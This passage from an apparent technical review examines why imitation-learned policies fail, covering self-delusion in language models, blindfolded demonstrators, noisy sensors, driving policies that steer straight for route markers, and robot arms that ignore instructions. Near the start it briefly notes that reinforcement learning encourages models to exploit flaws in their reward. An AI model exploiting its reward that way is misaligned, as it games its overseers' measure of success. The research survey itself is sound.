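Gao points out that the same thing happens when the model has all the expert's data but is worse at working things out. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a clone that is bad at it will rarely use one either. Conversely, a model that knows more than the expert gathers information it doesn't need. Gao expects the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because imitation gives them no incentive to match their confidence to their own knowledge. Reinforcement learning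 does give them one, because overconfidence lowers their reward, but it also encourages them to exploit flaws in the reward.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested what happens when the demonstrations contain only what the model knows. They took 3,468 prompts with written answers and asked a small language model several questions about each factual claim. They then removed the claims it couldn't consistently recall, and sometimes replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained. After training on the original answers, the model declined to write 4 of 500 biographies, and sources supported 36.0% of its claims in the rest. After training on the edited answers, it declined 252, and sources supported 56.2% of its claims in the rest. The number of supported claims fell by about half, so the model had become more cautious but not more knowledgeable,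 as we would expect from Gao's argument.

Hidden information can also distort how a model reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model mathematics problems together with their solutions. Its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from an average of 182.5 per answer to 8.8. Training the original model on 800 of these correct answers lowered its score on AIME 2024, a competition test, from 54.79 to 20.21, while training it on 800 correct answers written without the solutions lowered it only to 51.04. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so the larger drop could come from the lost expressions of doubt, the shorter working, or both.

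A language model can treat its own guess as evidence, an error called self-delusion. In an example by Douglas and colleagues, a model can't identify the author of a research paper and randomly names "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text the model continues. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model repeats the claim.

### Blindfolding the expert

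Engineers can also give the expert less information instead of giving the imitator more. If the expert in the two-box example doesn't know where the prize is, they open a box at random, and open the other one if they find the frog. P(a | θ) is then 1/2 for both boxes, so even a clone that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it assigns the correct probability of 1/2 to the prize being in that box. The clone can also learn from the recordings to open the other box after finding the frog.

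Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tried this with people who steered a robot arm to fit pegs into holes of matching shape. Ordinary demonstrators saw everything the robot's wrist cameras saw. For the "blindfolded" ones, software masked the shape of the hole, so they had to turn the peg and try different angles. The recordings used for training contained the full, unmasked images in both cases. In another variant, the researchers added random noise to the demonstrators' view. The policies below trained only on square and star-shaped pegs:

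| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |

An ordinary demonstrator sees how the hole is turned and rotates the peg to match. A clone can learn which rotation goes with each picture of a square or a star, but those pairings don't help with an ellipse. Trying different angles works for any shape. When the noise was heavy, the demonstrators often failed, and the robot learned little from them.

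Zisselman and colleagues support this explanation with a bound on how far the clone falls short of the best policy for each task. The part that concerns new tasks grows with

√(I / m)

where m is the number of different tasks in the demonstrations and I is the amount of information about the task that the expert's decisions draw on. In the two-box example, I is one bit for the informed expert and zero for the blindfolded one. By this formula, halving I helps as much as doubling the number of tasks, provided that the blindfolded expert still succeeds. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, so it covers video games but not the robot arm.

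In a maze game, the blindfolded players saw only their immediate surroundings. Policies trained on 2,000 of their runs scored 6.37 on new mazes, compared with 3.35 for policies trained on 2,000 ordinary runs. The blindfolded runs were longer, averaging 51.6 steps instead of 28.6, but adding ordinary runs until they had slightly more steps in total raised the score only to 3.65. The variety of the data might explain the gain, since the amount doesn't. A player who has to search goes into dead ends and comes back out, so the runs include examples of recovery, much as Pomerleau's shifted images showed ALVINN how to return to the middle of the road. The robot's improvement even on squares and stars fits this explanation.

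These clones could see the hole or the whole maze, so the experiments don't test self-delusion directly. They are closer to Gao's calculator example, in which the imitator has the expert's data but can't use it in the same way. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses information that the imitator lacks. Its method automatically hides this information from an expert program while the program learns the task, so that the imitator can copy the resulting behavior.

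### Noisy sensors

An imitator may also have a sensor that partly reveals the hidden fact. Bo and Ghassami (2026) show in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* that a clone can then be systematically wrong in a new setting, no matter how much data it has.

Suppose 20% of drives are icy, and the expert slows down only on those. A sensor reports ice on 90% of icy drives and 10% of dry ones. After a report, the probability of ice is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, so a clone that always picks the most likely action slows down, and it agrees with the expert on 90% of drives. If a new sensor gives false reports on half of the dry drives, the probability of ice after a report falls to 31%. The clone still slows down after every report, and its agreement with the expert drops to 58%.

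Bo and Ghassami propose a policy that ignores the sensor when it acts and picks the action the expert would take most often across all values of the hidden fact. They use the noisy measurements and the previous state only to estimate that action from the recordings. In simulations and in a test with intensive-care data, when the sensor changed, the policy's errors changed little, while the errors of a clone that used the sensor rose sharply. The patients' measurements were real, but the researchers simulated the treatment decisions because the records didn't include them.

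In the driving example, their policy would never slow down for ice, so it would agree with the expert on 80% of drives with either sensor. Their measure counts every disagreement equally, so a policy can be robust to a change of sensor and still be dangerous.

### False belief, wrong cue or wrong goal

The car that misses the ice keeps most of its skills, including steering, braking and following a route. But it can't find out whether the road is icy, because the drivers it copied already knew and so never showed it how to check. It still does a substantial task nearly optimally, since it drives as an expert would on a dry road. The slot-machine clone has no comparable task, because pulling the same arm repeatedly takes no skill.

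Forcing that clone to pull a different arm would show that it doesn't have the goal of pulling arm 3, though it seems to from the outside. Suppose it has pulled arm 3 twenty times, and someone then makes it pull arm 1 twenty times. If its history records the forced pulls like any others, and both arms pay out equally often, the clone is again as likely to pull arm 1 as arm 3. If arm 1 pays out more often, the clone will favor arm 1. A policy with the goal of pulling arm 3 would go back to arm 3.

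For the car and the slot-machine clone, "false belief" is the best of the three descriptions because it predicts more about how the policy will fail. "Wrong cue" is also accurate, since the policy's own past action, like the brake light, is a cue that was reliable in the recordings and stops being reliable when the policy takes over. But a car that only repeated its last action would go straight on at a bend, whereas a car that had wrongly inferred a dry road would take the bend at dry-road speed. The same inference would also make it follow other cars too closely and brake too late.

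It doesn't fit every imitator with missing information. Before it picks a box, the two-box clone correctly gives each a probability of 1/2, and its only fault is acting without trying to find out more. The clone forms the false belief when it treats its own choice as evidence.

The calculations also describe an ideal predictor, and a real network might have learned separate habits with similar effects. Looking inside the network might not settle this, because finding a belief there doesn't show that it controls what the network does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in a simple grid world could act badly even though the relevant information was still available inside the model. Another test would be to let the car's wheels slip briefly on a straight road. If the car then slowed down for bends, left larger gaps and braked earlier, all without further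 training, the simplest explanation would be that the network had made a single inference about the road.

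## Driving policies that steer straight for the next route marker

A camera doesn't show a self-driving car which way to turn at the next junction, so engineers also give the policy information about the route. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, early cloned policies received commands such as "turn right at the next junction". Later ones received target points, which are the coordinates of markers in the center of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average.

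In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why the policies with markers drove so well. These policies completed most of the distance on routes of about 1.5 km, though their steering errors should have compounded. They had learned from fixed recordings, without the shifted images that Pomerleau used to teach ALVINN to recover. Jaeger and colleagues found that when such a policy is in an unfamiliar position, it steers toward the nearest marker. This returns the car to its lane if the marker is close, but can take it into oncoming traffic if the marker is beyond a turn.

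### How markers undo steering errors

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two versions of TransFuser, a policy that uses a camera and a laser scanner. One version received the next marker and the other received a command. They did the same with AIM, a simpler policy without the scanner, and tested all the policies in two towns not in the training data. A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 meters from its lane.

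| Policy | Share of route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser with commands | 56% | 0.86 |
| TransFuser with commands and shifted images | 54% | 0.99 |
| TransFuser with markers | 84% | 0.00 |
| AIM with commands | 50% | 0.96 |
| AIM with markers | 86% | 0.00 |

The difference is large for both policies, but these figures don't separate wrong turns from failures to return to the lane. Jaeger and colleagues therefore also forced cars out of their lanes. The policies with markers planned a path toward the nearest marker and drove back. In one case the car was on the sidewalk, and the TransFuser with commands got stuck there. These individual examples show recovery directly, but without a measured success rate.

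The quadratic bound indicates how much such recoveries could help. Suppose a route has T steps and m markers, and each marker puts the car fully back on course. Errors then compound only over the T/m steps between markers, so the bound on the extra cost becomes

m · (T/m)² · ε = T²ε / m

A 1,500-meter route with a marker every 30 meters has 50 markers, which would reduce the worst case to a fiftieth.

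The markers kept the cars on their routes but did not make them drive more safely. CARLA's driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic violation. AIM scored 27 with commands and 26 with markers, although it covered far more of the route with markers.

### Cutting the corner

The expert's path in the recordings always passes through the markers. On a fairly straight road, steering for the next marker therefore produces almost the same path as following the lane, so the two are hard to tell apart from the recordings.

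Following the road and steering straight for the next marker produce different paths at a corner. Suppose a car is 20 meters before a left turn, and the next marker is 20 meters past the turn. The route along the road is 40 meters, while the straight line to the marker is about 28 meters and leaves the lane at 45 degrees. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car that cuts a left turn crosses the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser and another policy, TCP, driving into the opposing lane at night because their planned paths tilted toward a distant marker. In a right turn with the marker far past it, both policies planned paths that left the road.

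The policy should use the marker, unlike the brake light, because the marker shows where the route goes. De Haan and colleagues' remedy of hiding the nuisance cue would therefore remove information the car needs. The policy wrongly steers straight toward the marker instead of using it to choose among the visible roads.

### An accurate map and a path that ignores it

TransFuser also learns to produce an overhead map of its surroundings, with the road and lane markings labeled, as a side task meant to make its internal features more useful for driving. When Jaeger and colleagues laid this map over the scene in which TransFuser cut the corner, the map was quite accurate. The network had located the road correctly but planned a path that did not follow it.

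This might seem to meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the capability is intact, which requires that a little tuning would make the model do the intended task well. Whether it would depends on how the information travels through the network. The encoder turns the sensor data into an 8-by-8 grid, where each cell holds a list of features, f_ij, for one patch of ground. The part that draws the map uses the whole grid. The part that plans the path receives only the average over all 64 cells:

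h = (1/64) Σ f_ij

Because h is an average over the cells, swapping two of them leaves it unchanged. Unless the features encode their position, h can indicate that there is a road nearby but not where it bends. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that this averaging keeps the planner from using the road information well. The map then shows what the encoder has extracted rather than what the planner receives, and a little tuning of the planner might not be enough.

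Some information about the road must still get through the averaging step, because the version given commands instead of markers completed 56% of its routes with the same step.

A later experiment by Jaeger and colleagues comes closer to testing the capability. They trained an encoder only on perception tasks, including the map, then froze it and trained a new planner that could use the whole grid. This policy completed 97% of its routes, compared with 92% when the encoder continued to learn along with the planner, but it hit other vehicles more often (1.21 collisions per km instead of 0.79). Features learned without any driving task were therefore enough to follow a route. However, the planner needed a full round of training and still received the markers, so it is plausible but not established that the capability was intact.

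A more direct test would freeze the encoder of the TransFuser that cuts corners and briefly retrain its planner on turns with distant markers. If the network learned to follow the road from far fewer examples than a new network needs, it would meet Shah and colleagues' condition. If it learned only after engineers replaced the averaging step, the original network represented the road well but could not use that representation to steer.

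Other driving policies show the same mismatch between perception and planning. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven policies on pairs of routes that differ in one factor. In one example where vehicles blocked the entire road, TransFuser++, an improved version of TransFuser, detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and it crashed. When cars were parked at unusual angles, TransFuser++ often predicted the usual angle but sometimes still drove around the car successfully. The perception output, whether accurate or not, is therefore weak evidence about what the planner uses.

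### Repairing the planner

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging step with a transformer decoder, which keeps the position of each cell and lets the planner give more weight to the cells it needs. They then added training images from a second camera, shifted by up to 1 meter and rotated by up to 5 degrees. In CARLA, static objects such as poles stand only outside the lanes, so hitting one is a sign that the car has left its lane.

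| TransFuser with markers | Driving score | Share of route completed | Collisions with static objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 39 | 84% | 1.04 |
| Transformer decoder | 43 | 93% | 0.55 |
| Transformer decoder and shifted images | 49 | 90% | 0.10 |

The shifted images had not helped the version with commands, but here they cut collisions with static objects to about a fifth. These changes became part of TransFuser++.

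TransFuser++ still relied too much on the markers. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that when a marker was in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle, the policy steered aggressively toward it and ignored hazards. This happened even in clear weather and light traffic, so better perception alone was unlikely to solve the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a single marker doesn't specify a maneuver such as a lane change, whereas the expert program follows a dense route. Second, the marker entered the network too late, after the transformer decoder had processed the scene. A small recurrent network then converted the decoder's output into a path, starting from the marker's position. At that stage, the marker could outweigh the scene without the network properly combining the two.

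Nguyen and colleagues removed the recurrent network and supplied the marker alongside the scene features. On a benchmark of 36 routes, each about 2 km long, this raised the driving score from 34 to 41. Supplying the previous, current and next markers, and switching to the next one sooner, raised it to 42, a gain within the variation between training runs. On a benchmark of shorter routes, the same two steps raised the score from 85 to 87 and then to 89. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that giving TransFuser++ a second marker lowered its score from 85 to 82. The difference fits Nguyen and colleagues' view that extra markers help only if they enter the network in the right place, although the two groups also used different data.

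After the repair, most kinds of infraction became rarer, but route deviations increased because the policy returned less sharply to the markers after leaving its route. The shortcut had helped the policy get back on route, and weakening it revealed that the policy had no other reliable way to recover.

### Too much influence or too little

Policies can also rely too little on navigation information. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) tested policies on recorded scenes from 1,512 real intersections, giving each policy every command the road layout allowed. A version of TransFuser that receives commands planned a path along the requested road in only 67.5% of cases. Each scene in its training data had a single command, so the network could often predict the driver's path from the scene alone. Training on alternative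 commands raised the figure to 81.5%, although a combined score for safety, progress and comfort fell from 83.4 to 72.6.

*Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that random commands barely changed planning scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving. Four points spaced 10 meters apart worked best as navigation input. Denser points constrained the planner too much when it had to avoid an obstacle.

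The car's own speed can also become a shortcut, as it did for the cars that got stuck in Codevilla and colleagues' work. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blame designs that mix the car's motion into the scene features too early. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the route marker enters too late. The two explanations are compatible because both designs let the planner predict well from one strong cue while using little of the scene.

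### When the benchmark does the steering

When a car returns to its route markers, the controller is sometimes responsible rather than the policy. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark. Its standard controller converts a planned path into steering but often replaces the policy's steering angle with the angle toward the next marker. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames.

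The researchers turned this feature off and tested two well-known policies, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. Someone watching only the cars could have credited UniAD with a recovery skill that came from the controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD perceived its surroundings well but that its planner made little use of what it perceived.

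For comparison, they ran a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 meters per second, and steers only toward the next marker. It scored 48.6, within five points of both policies under the standard controller. Its steering amounts to the following rule, up to a scaling factor:

steering angle = arctan(y / x)

where the marker is x meters ahead of the car and y meters to the side. Steering for markers is therefore enough to earn a respectable score on these routes, and a respectable score is little evidence of anything more sophisticated.

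### Moving the marker

The evidence for a wrong goal comes from the forced displacements. A car pushed into the wrong lane or onto the sidewalk still heads for the same place, even from positions that never appeared in the recordings. None of the other cloned policies considered so far does this as clearly. Engineers supply the marker, but the policy could still have a goal, just as a taxi driver has a destination after getting the address from someone else.

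Jaeger and colleagues describe the behavior as a shortcut, but the steering rule above explains the same recoveries. That rule makes the car a little like a thermostat, with the marker as its temperature setting. We can't tell from ordinary driving which description is better. On the test routes, their final policy steered toward the marker's side 92% of the time, and the expert did so 93% of the time.

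A better test is to move the marker and leave everything else unchanged. This is easy because the marker is a pair of coordinates, so the camera image can stay the same. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) ran a similar test on a policy that receives a list of nearby objects. They rotated the car in scenes where it should have waited for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. At a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees, the policy's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The policy had learned that a car already turning out to pass has a clear road, because the expert turned out only when the road was clear.

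If the marker moves into the next lane, a policy that aims to follow the road safely should at least check for traffic before changing lanes. Nguyen and colleagues' observation that TransFuser++ steers aggressively toward such markers suggests it doesn't have this aim. But the steering can't show whether the policy aims to reach the marker or merely turns toward it. Corner cutting can't show this either, because it is also a quick way to reach a marker if staying in the lane doesn't matter.

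One could separate these two possibilities by putting a marker 20 meters ahead, behind a parked truck, with a clear way around it. A policy that aims to reach the marker should go around the truck, as the CoinRun agent gets past obstacles on its way to the end of the level. A policy that only turns toward the marker would drive into the truck. The marker should stay at a familiar distance, because Nguyen and colleagues found that markers far away or behind the car could make the planned path fail completely, and such a capability failure would hide any goal the policy had.

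The existing evidence favors the simple rule of steering toward the next marker. TransFuser++ ignored hazards on the way to a marker, although it can avoid many of them in ordinary driving. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that after passing roadworks it often stayed in the oncoming lane once the traffic cones were out of the camera's view. Markers in their benchmark could be up to 200 meters apart. A marker 100 meters ahead and one lane over, about 3.5 meters to the side, is only 2 degrees off a straight course, so a rule that turns toward it would bring the car back very slowly. A policy that aimed to return to its route would change lanes before the next oncoming car arrived.

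## Robot arms that do the familiar task instead of the requested one

A robot arm that can do many tasks needs an input that selects one. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), this input is a written instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three VLAs in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke instead, which was a task from their training data.

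A robot arm that does the familiar task instead of the requested one looks more purposeful than a car that stays stopped, but its behavior has at least three possible explanations. The robot may be replaying a memorized movement, tracking a familiar object wherever it is, or competently carrying out a familiar task despite being told to do something else.

### How a camera angle can replace an instruction

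A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. As Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, this network processes the camera images and the instruction. It then either outputs the robot's movements itself or passes its results to a second network, the action expert, which generates them. Engineers usually train the system by behavioral cloning (BC) on robot demonstrations.

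Demonstrations are expensive, so engineers pool recordings from many laboratories. Open X-Embodiment, an open collection, has more than a million episodes, but each laboratory contributed its own robot, tables, camera positions and short list of tasks. One laboratory might film from the left and always ask for the cup, while another films from the right and always asks for the plate. On that data, a policy that relies on the instruction and one that relies on the camera angle make the same predictions and have the same loss.

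Xing and colleagues compared the first image of each episode across 27 of the collection's sub-datasets. Images within a sub-dataset varied far less than those in ordinary vision datasets. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the vision datasets by the paper's measure. Images from different sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, which the researchers call fragmentation. The instructions differed less between laboratories because most were for similar actions, such as picking up, placing, opening and closing. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks learn the large visual differences first and rely on them instead of the text.

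They also calculate how strongly such a collection ties a relevant factor u, such as the instruction, to an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. Take two sub-datasets of equal weight that have no instruction or viewpoint in common, and suppose that u and v are independent within each one. Then

2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I is the information that u and v share, in bits; H is entropy, a measure of variety; and C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. If each laboratory has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, meaning the viewpoint predicts the instruction perfectly. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is 1/3.

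The shared information, I, is one bit in both cases because the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory. But the viewpoint no longer determines which of the laboratory's four instructions applies, so the policy has to use the text to choose among them. Removing the remaining bit requires overlap between the sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the correlation falls as this overlap grows.

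### Crossing the camera angles

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. They trained policies on two sub-datasets, each with its own object positions, instructions and range of viewpoints. They then tested each policy with the positions and instructions from one sub-dataset and the viewpoints from the other.

The policies followed the viewpoint and never succeeded when the sub-datasets had little internal variety or a large gap between them. More variety or a smaller gap generally reduced their reliance on viewpoint. This was true even for π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence that had already trained on large robot datasets. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they learned to do the requested task, so a policy that no longer uses a shortcut may still fail at the task.

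More variety in the data can also make the problem worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success of MiniVLA, a smaller model, dropped to zero. The extra viewpoints had split the data into ten pieces, each with a cue that identified its task.

The researchers trained π0 to control a real arm, using demonstrations with one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. They then tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The other used an image-generating model to show each recorded scene from the other viewpoint. Human raters scored how much the viewpoint led the robot to do the wrong task, with 0 meaning no shortcut.

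| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with crossed viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding a third object worked best, even though the demonstrations of the first two stayed the same. This also added recordings, which might account for part of the gain, but the generated views helped without any new demonstrations. In another experiment, swapping objects between the images of two sub-datasets reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

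### Different networks, same demonstrations

The data don't fully determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues repeated the crossed-viewpoint test with more VLAs and counted a run as taking the shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl's location. They also tried a new training method called task scrubbing. The table shows the results for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs.

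| Policy | Success | Shortcut rate | Success after scrubbing | Shortcut rate after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and its successor π0.5, yet it never took the shortcut of going for the wrong bowl. It still failed in 90% of the crossed tests. Replacing its vision-language model with others generally made it more prone to the shortcut, even when the replacement scored better on general benchmarks.

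To see where the cue takes effect, Gerigk and colleagues compared the network's internal state h in a crossed test with its average states in training. One average, c_task, comes from demonstrations of the requested task, and the other, c_cue, from demonstrations with the same viewpoint:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive m means the state is closer to the one for the viewpoint's usual task. Although m uses only the first image of each run, it closely tracked the shortcut rate across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference. The researchers then blocked information from the image or the instruction at single layers. Visual information moved the state toward the wrong task in the early layers of all three models they examined. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in the models more prone to the shortcut, the correction was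 weak or reversed.

Task scrubbing makes it harder for the model to use the image to identify the task. A small classifier tries to predict the task from the visual features alone, and training changes those features to make the prediction harder. Wen and colleagues used a similar adversary to make a car's or robot's previous action harder to predict. With task scrubbing, however, the information remained, and new classifiers could still identify the task from the image after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more stable signal. The method failed in one of the three runs with π0.5, and it has been tested with only two tasks at a time.

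### Changing one thing at a time

Standard LIBERO scores are little help in judging any of this, because the test tasks are the training tasks with barely noticeable changes in object position. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task or the surroundings. Each change tests a different ability, as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) points out, so the results can separate robustness to changes in appearance from robustness to a new position or task.

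On standard LIBERO, π0 and π0.5 succeed more than 90% of the time, and OpenVLA about three-quarters of the time. On the LIBERO-Goal task suite, a change of position reduced OpenVLA and π0 to 0% and π0.5 to at most 38%. Success rates also fell to nearly zero when the task changed, even if the new task combined parts of training tasks. In a test with gradually larger displacements, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

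The individual runs are more informative than the scores. In one task, the robot was told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movement as before and picked up the dressing.

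In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of milder changes. OpenVLA-OFT in the table is a version of OpenVLA trained with an improved method.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
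| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

π0 did much better here than in Zhou and colleagues' position test partly because the layout changes include both adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. The added objects hardly affected π0 and several other policies, but moving the target reduced their success considerably.

Some of this weakness has since disappeared. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 85.7% for π0.5 and 87.8% for its own policy across all the LIBERO-Plus changes. Its policy also succeeds 96.2% of the time from altered starting poses. Better training data also helps. When Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses.

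A policy can score well with reworded instructions without using them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the object suite hardly changed. When they changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep handling the original object.

### A new instruction in an old scene

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how often a robot completes the old task when it has a new instruction. They kept LIBERO's scene layouts but asked for other feasible tasks, some of them with objects that had been mere background in training. Their 50 test tasks gave these average results:

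| Policy | Completes the requested task | Completes the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT did the wrong task almost as reliably as it did the right one in ordinary tests. Without any instruction, it still succeeded in 98.2% of the standard object tasks, where the scene reveals the task, but only 10% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. A robot that always did the same one of those ten tasks would succeed at about that rate.

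The familiar object seems to cause much of the problem. When Fang and colleagues removed it from 15 of the scenes and kept the new instructions, π0.5's success rate on the requested tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. π0.5 could therefore do many of these tasks but tended not to when the familiar object was there. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, so it may be unable to do most of them.

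The researchers' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, compares the movement a policy predicts with the instruction to the movement predicted from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω · (a_both − a_image)

Suppose the image alone leads to a movement 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces it to 6 cm. With a guidance weight of ω = 1.5, the arm moves 4 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 2 cm to the right. When guidance was applied to π0.5 using a separately trained image-only network, success at the requested tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and completion of the old ones fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The arm therefore often stopped doing the old task without completing the requested one. Too large an ω also makes the movements inaccurate.

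Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative task. They randomized the objects' positions between trials, which makes a memorized path much less useful. In a scene where the familiar object was a cup, the robot succeeded in five of ten trials when asked for a cube that was not in these demonstrations. In four of the five failures, it repeated the behavior it had learned for the cup.

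### What can and can't come from inside the network

A policy that ignores an instruction may still represent it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could tell from a VLA's internal activity which kind of prompt it had received, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. In four of five VLAs, editing the activity of the vision-language model could also make the robot choose the right task without an instruction. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not have this effect.

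In their main experiment, the researchers recorded the action expert's activity during task A, then copied it over the expert's activity at every step while the robot faced the scene and instruction for task B. In simulation, π0.5 followed the movement for task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. A real arm did the recorded task in all 26 trials when the activity was copied in one direction between tasks, and in 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place, the arm went to the old place in all 50 trials, even when that place was empty or held a different block.

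Grant and colleagues conclude that the networks contain motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains the failures on LIBERO-PRO. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert with recorded activity, at all the positions that encode the movement. That late in the network, the recorded activity may largely fix the output, leaving the camera image little influence. Even if the recorded policy had looked at the object, playing back its activity would still send the arm to the object's old position. The effect was also much smaller in two other VLAs, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

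In the same experiment's control condition, without the copied activity, the real arm did go to the moved object. In 49 trials, it also never did the recorded task when the instruction asked for the other one. This π0.5 model could therefore track an object moved 10 to 15 cm and follow an instruction, at least with the seven tasks it had learned.

Other studies look for memorization in individual features. They extract these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Gerigk and colleagues cite work by Swann and colleagues that found features associated with memorized trajectories. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes memorized features as those that respond to a particular episode, object or short piece of a trajectory. It sorts features partly by how many episodes they appear in and how long they stay active.

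Such statistics can't show how a feature affects the robot's behavior. A feature that is active in only one episode might drive a stored movement, or it might recognize an object that appears only in that episode. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore scores features against events in the robot's actual runs. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann's group could also steer which object π0.5 chose by changing features while the prompt was empty. This result is easier to explain if the model stored a target than if it stored a path.

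### Lifting an empty gripper

A robot can also fall back on habit in the middle of a task. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to put named objects in named containers on a real table. Each layout combined six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items, so the robot could not rely on a few memorized paths. An object placed near the wrist camera, away from the path to the target, diverted the robot in 68% of trials. The robot lifted its gripper in 82% of trials when the gripper had closed on nothing, compared with 94% when it held an object.

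Nearly every successful demonstration contains a lift after the gripper closes, so the policy has almost no examples of what else to do. Liu and colleagues also describe a similar failure with language instructions, where a policy that has only picked up bowls may grasp one when told to push it.

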